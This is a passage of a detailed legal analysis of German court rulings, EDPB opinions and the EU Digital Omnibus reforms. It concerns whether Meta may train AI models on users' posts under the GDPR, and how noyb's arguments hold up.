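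The court's treatment of special category data is the hardest part of its ruling to defend. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges treated what people reveal about themselves separately from what they reveal about others. The court considered that someone who mentions their own illness in a public post has "manifestly made public" that information, since an average user must know that anyone can see it. This is arguable, although in paragraph 82 of *Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU required a clear choice, made through settings that the user fully understood.

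For information about other people, the Cologne court held that the ban in Article 9 takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. On this view Meta may train on Lena's comment about Marek's multiple sclerosis until Marek, who does not know about it, complains. The idea resembles the delisting of search results. It is difficult to reconcile with *Bundeskartellamt*:

- The ban covers information about "any other natural person", not just users (paragraph 68).
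- It applies whatever the purpose of the processing (paragraph 70).
- The exception for public data does not cover data about anyone except the person who published it (paragraph 75).
- If a company collects a dataset in bulk and cannot separate the items at that point, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies (paragraph 89).

Paragraph 89 could be a serious problem for Meta and anyone else who trains on bulk text. Meta's best answer would be that it can filter the data before training, but it would have to show that the filters catch remarks like Lena's. Heise online reported that the Cologne judges were not entirely sure about their reading.

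The court also rejected the Digital Markets Act argument, which noyb had also made in its letter. It held that Meta "combines" data only if it deliberately links one person's Facebook and Instagram data, so putting partly de-identified fragments from both services into one unstructured dataset does not count. The judges conceded that the English word "combining" could cover either case and that some German scholars disagree. They relied partly on the Act's consent rule, which assumes that an individual user can agree to the combination.

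Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objected that this ignores the Act's aim, which is to stop the largest platforms from turning their stores of data into an advantage that competitors cannot match. Meta gains that advantage whether or not it links the data to individuals. Pesch, who teaches law at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, also reported that the judges had said at the hearing that the plan would clearly violate the Act. They reportedly suggested that Meta delay training by two or three months, or start with one platform, and Meta refused. The next day the judges ruled the other way. This account of the hearing comes from two unnamed attendees, one of them on the consumer group's side. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, so the reversal does not show that the ruling is wrong.

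Pesch's criticism of the evidence is more useful. The court relied on statements by a Meta manager that, according to the same two people, did not meet the formal requirements for sworn statements. Pesch also argued that researchers know too little about how models leak personal data, or generate false claims about people, for a court to be confident that the risks are low. Meta had the burden of proof, so this uncertainty should count against it, but it counts for much less in interim proceedings because the standard of proof is low.

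The court deferred to one regulator before its own judgment led a more sceptical one to back down. By Pesch's account, the judges said at the hearing that they would probably have to follow the assessment of the DPC, which had not decided whether the training was lawful. The DPC had published a short statement the night before, without citing a single provision of the GDPR. The Hamburg regulator had announced an urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

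Lawyers who advise companies have viewed the ruling more favourably. Freshfields (2025) thought the court had "convincingly dismissed" the application, and Taylor Wessing (2025) recommended the reasoning to any company that wants to train AI on customer data. The court's reasoning on Meta's plan is the fullest that noyb has had to answer from any court, but it binds neither the CJEU nor courts in other countries. Nobody can appeal the interim decision, but *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a report on boerse.de, said the consumer group would consider bringing full proceedings.

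### Schleswig-Holstein: too late for an injunction

On 27 June 2025 SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, to stop the training, which was already under way. Pesch reported that the court dismissed the application on 12 August because it was not urgent enough. SOMI had known about Meta's plan since 14 April and had waited too long. The court did not decide whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

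Pesch thought this unfair to SOMI, because stopping an ongoing violation is a different claim from preventing a future one, and Meta had kept changing what it said about the training. But noyb knew of the plan as early as SOMI did, so a German court would probably reject an urgent application from noyb for the same reason. An ordinary lawsuit would not need to be urgent, and the judges hearing it could refer the question about Article 9 to the CJEU.

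## How has noyb answered Opinion 28/2024 and the planned change to the GDPR?

noyb does not appear to have published a detailed reply to Opinion 28/2024, and its letter to Meta of May 2025 does not mention it. The Opinion contradicts noyb's arguments less than one might expect, and on some points it helps them. noyb has been much louder about the planned change to the GDPR. In October 2026, noyb (2026) called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that would automatically make AI processing lawful, which is probably an overstatement.

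### What the EDPB decided

When the DPC asked for the Opinion in September 2024, national regulators had no common position on AI models. The DPC wanted to know when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interest, and what follows if a company trained a model unlawfully.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB did not rule out legitimate interest for AI training, and told regulators to apply the three-step test case by case. That contradicts the view that AI training always needs consent, though noyb had not quite gone that far. In noyb's May 2025 statement, Schrems called the assessment "always a multi-factor test" and said that all the factors seemed to go against Meta.

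Parts of the Opinion support noyb's argument. The EDPB expects a company to explain what type of model it is building and what the model should do, which is close to noyb's 2024 objection that Meta had named only a technology. On necessity, the EDPB cited the passage in *KNLTB* about asking members first, and noted that a company with a direct relationship to the people in the data may have less intrusive options than one without. The EDPB did not conclude that Meta must ask its users, but the reference to *KNLTB* makes it harder for Meta than for a web scraper to argue that asking is impractical.

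The EDPB told regulators to assess people's reasonable expectations by considering factors such as whether the data was public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether people knew their data was online at all. The answers will differ between people on Facebook. Someone who wrote a public post last year has less reason to be surprised by AI training than someone whom a friend named in a post in 2009.

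The part of the EDPB's opinion that helps Meta most is its discussion of mitigating measures. If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards that reduce the impact on those people, which may change the outcome. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting between collecting the data and training on it, and erasing data on request even where the GDPR does not require it. But steps that the law already requires do not count as mitigating measures.

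### Does Meta's opt-out count as a safeguard?

noyb argued in its letter that a right to object which Meta fully honours only before training cannot count as mitigation. If Meta offers less than the law requires, noyb reasons, it has not reduced the harm to anyone.

The EDPB's position partly supports this. It gives an unconditional opt-out before processing starts as an example of a mitigating measure. Such an opt-out goes further than Article 21, because people need no reasons and the company cannot refuse, but it can only add to the right to object, not replace it. Meta's form gives this opt-out to people who object early, but Meta may be offering less than Article 21 requires to people who object after training, because it cannot remove the influence of their posts from the model.

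Whether Meta breaches Article 21 when someone objects late depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, it holds no data about that person for Meta to stop processing. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's training data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Large language models sometimes memorise text, so noyb has good reason to doubt that Meta's models would meet this standard, but the EDPB wants regulators to check each model separately.

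In its statement of 21 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission listed the safeguards that Meta had adopted. It did not separate the extra ones from those that the GDPR already requires. A rough attempt to do so looks like this:

| Safeguard on the DPC's list | Does it go beyond the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Notices to all users in both 2024 and 2025 | Partly; Meta has to inform people, but perhaps not twice |
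| An easier objection form that works in the apps and across Europe, open for over a year | Partly; people must be able to object, but Meta need not accept every objection |
| Advice on switching all published posts to private | Probably |
| De-identification, filters on the training data and filters on the model's output | It depends on how much of this the rule on data minimisation already demands |
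| Updated assessments of legitimate interest, risks and compatible purposes | Mostly not; Meta has to be able to justify its processing anyway |

The technical filters could matter most, because they would also protect people who never saw a notice. Meta was due to report to the DPC in October 2025 on how well the filters work.

### Did the regulators give Meta a green light?

In its April 2025 announcement, Meta welcomed the Opinion and said it had affirmed that the company's original approach met its legal obligations. This is a stretch, because the EDPB did not assess any company's plan. According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta "reassessed its proposal" after the Opinion and then made further changes in response to the DPC's recommendations, so the final plan differed slightly from the original. Meta could fairly have said that the EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible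 basis for developing a chatbot and regards an unconditional opt-out as a useful safeguard.

noyb denied that Meta had any "green light" a week before the DPC published its statement, and nothing in the statement contradicts noyb. The DPC did not declare the training lawful, and said it would continue to assess compliance. It later explained how such engagement works in Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which describes supervision as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. A company can therefore go through the whole process without getting a ruling.

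noyb was less fair when it said that regulators "just stay silent". The DPC read Meta's plans, collected feedback from other regulators and got Meta to change several things before launch. It just did not answer noyb's question, which was whether Meta needed consent. noyb also complained that many regulators were simply telling people to opt out, leaving users to do the work. The DPC's statement gives some support to this complaint, since it reminded people to review their privacy settings regularly.

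### What happens to an unlawfully trained model?

noyb says a successful injunction would force Meta to delete any illegally trained model. The EDPB was more cautious about what regulators can do. Before ordering a company to delete a model, a regulator should consider whether erasing part of the dataset would be enough, and it may take into account whether retraining would solve the problem. noyb was talking about courts, to which the Opinion is not addressed, but a judge would probably also hesitate to order the deletion of a whole model if a cheaper remedy worked.

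The EDPB also considered what unlawful training means for later use of the model:

- If the developer runs a model that still contains personal data, and relies on legitimate interest to do so, the unlawful training counts in the assessment.
- If another company runs such a model, it should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. It cannot ignore a regulator's or court's finding of an infringement.
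- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect its later use.

The duty to check could matter a good deal for Meta's Llama models, which other companies download and run themselves. A ruling against Meta would not delete these copies but would make them legally risky for businesses in the EU to use. The rule on anonymous models is less helpful to noyb because a company could keep a model it trained unlawfully, though regulators could still penalise the training.

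### Web scraping

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines cover private organisations that train on data from outside websites, but not a company's use of its own data. They therefore do not address whether Meta may train on Facebook posts, although they are relevant to any text it scrapes from the rest of the web.

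The EDPB again accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis, subject to the three-step test. It suggested that scrapers avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out certain kinds of data, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible. Scrapers may not have to inform people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. None of this contradicts noyb's case against Meta, which relies heavily on Meta's ability to ask its users for consent. But it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI training needs opt-in consent.

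On special category data, the EDPB moved some way towards the Cologne court's position. It said that *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a CJEU judgment about search engines, can be relevant when a scraper picks up sensitive data incidentally. In that case the CJEU applied the Article 9 ban to a search engine only within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB added the condition that the company must take measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data. A company whose scraper picked up Lena's comment about Marek might therefore be excused if it had tried to filter out health information, but it would have a much weaker defence if it had not.

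### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c, as quoted by SealMetrics, a web analytics company, opens by referring to processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating an AI system or model. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognise this as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. Companies would also have to minimise the data, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object.

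In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the planned change as long as it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The member states instead removed the article from their draft of 15 April. The removal turned out to be less definitive than Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported.

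Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a new draft on 21 May included language suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interest. The draft does not seem to have restored Article 88c. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI after "the removal of Article 88c". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said that what was left of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

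The article came back while Ireland held the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 21 September, noyb (2026) published a leaked Irish draft that included the article, renumbered 88bis. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed negotiating position.

### Would Article 88bis make AI training automatically lawful?

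noyb says that processing personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful under the Council's text. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from a German website about AI, gives a different account. By this account, Article 88bis lets companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test survives because it is part of that clause. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reported that Article 6 would remain the legal basis.

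If the article refers to Article 6(1)(f) in this way, noyb is wrong to say "automatically", because a company would still have to show that it needs the data and could fail the balancing test. Schrems was more careful in noyb's press release, saying that AI companies' profits would "typically trump" people's right to privacy.

The word "typically" is harder to dismiss. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement on the leaked draft by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, treats the balancing test as still in force but warns of a "legislative presumption" that AI processing is valuable to society. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, raised a similar concern about an earlier draft. A judge might well hesitate to rule against AI training after lawmakers had expressly said that legitimate interest can cover it.

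The article would change little at the first step, because the CJEU and the EDPB already take a generous view of what counts as a legitimate interest. It also could not change what people expected when they posted in 2009, and the CJEU would have to read it in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. The article would probably help companies most in close cases, and it might discourage regulators from bringing those cases.

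noyb has a better argument about safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duty in Article 24 to take suitable measures. noyb points out that both would apply anyway. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas Article 21 lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds. On this point the governments' version is worse for users than the Commission's.

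noyb may have missed a small improvement, however. According to KIberblick, the Council wants the right to object to apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis. Article 21 currently covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, but not, for example, processing based on a contract. The addition would not help Facebook users whose posts Meta uses under legitimate interest, because they already have that right.

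### The changes to sensitive and pseudonymised data

The Council's text would also add an exception to the Article 9 ban for special category data that ends up in training data incidentally. This could help AI companies more than Article 88bis. Companies would not be allowed to collect such data deliberately. If they found any, they would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

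Under this exception, Meta could probably train on a dataset that happened to include Lena's comment, as long as it was not looking for health data. If Meta found the remark about Marek's illness, it would have to delete it. This would give Marek some protection, but he would still have no say beforehand. noyb could no longer argue that one such comment brings the whole dataset under the ban.

The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged but added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, which is data stripped of names and other direct identifiers. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. A developer that bought it for training might then need neither consent nor legitimate interest. This would not help Meta with data on its own users, because it can identify them.

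### Did Germany support the change?

noyb wrote that the Council approved the change "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". Rudl reported that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia.

The two accounts concern different things. The governments voted on the whole package, which also covers cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the likely effects first. It also wanted websites to be able to ask users about cookies again after three months instead of four and, according to KIberblick, it wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. None of these objections is specifically about Article 88bis. In September, noyb had linked to written comments from Germany and described them as a proposal for "massive liberalization" in favour of AI companies.

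Germany therefore seems to have supported easier rules for AI while opposing the package that contained them. In its September statement, noyb said that the proposal had Germany's support, and it used almost the same words after the vote. By then the wording was misleading, because readers would assume that Germany had voted yes.

### The case for the reform

The Irish government's argument is mainly economic. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, as saying the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Lawyers have emphasised legal certainty. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* welcomed the Commission's proposals as clarifying areas where the current rules are hard to apply, and did not see them as a fundamental policy change.

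Another argument against relying on consent is practical. SealMetrics points out that a developer cannot get consent from everyone whose data appears in text scraped from the web, and argues that the developer would have to retrain the model whenever someone withdrew consent. This argument is more persuasive for scraped data than for posts by Meta's own users.

Supporters of Article 88bis cannot easily promise both a large gain in legal certainty and no loss of protection. Most of the uncertainty is in the balancing step, so if the article leaves that step as it is, companies will still not know whether they would win. If the article does give them much more certainty, it must do so by tilting the balance in their favour, which is what noyb and the teachers' unions object to.

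noyb also disputes the economic case. It expects the main winners to be American companies such as Google and Meta, which have collected Europeans' data for decades, while most European companies have neither as much data nor as much capital. This is plausible for data that a company already holds. European developers that scrape the web would benefit too, so the reform would not help only the largest platforms.

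Some people who would have to apply the new rules are also sceptical. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. Companies such as Meta already use personal data in this way under legitimate interest, so the respondents may have objected to current practice as much as to the change.

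The European Parliament still has to agree its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were far apart and that campaign groups were calling the AI clause a blanket permission. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.
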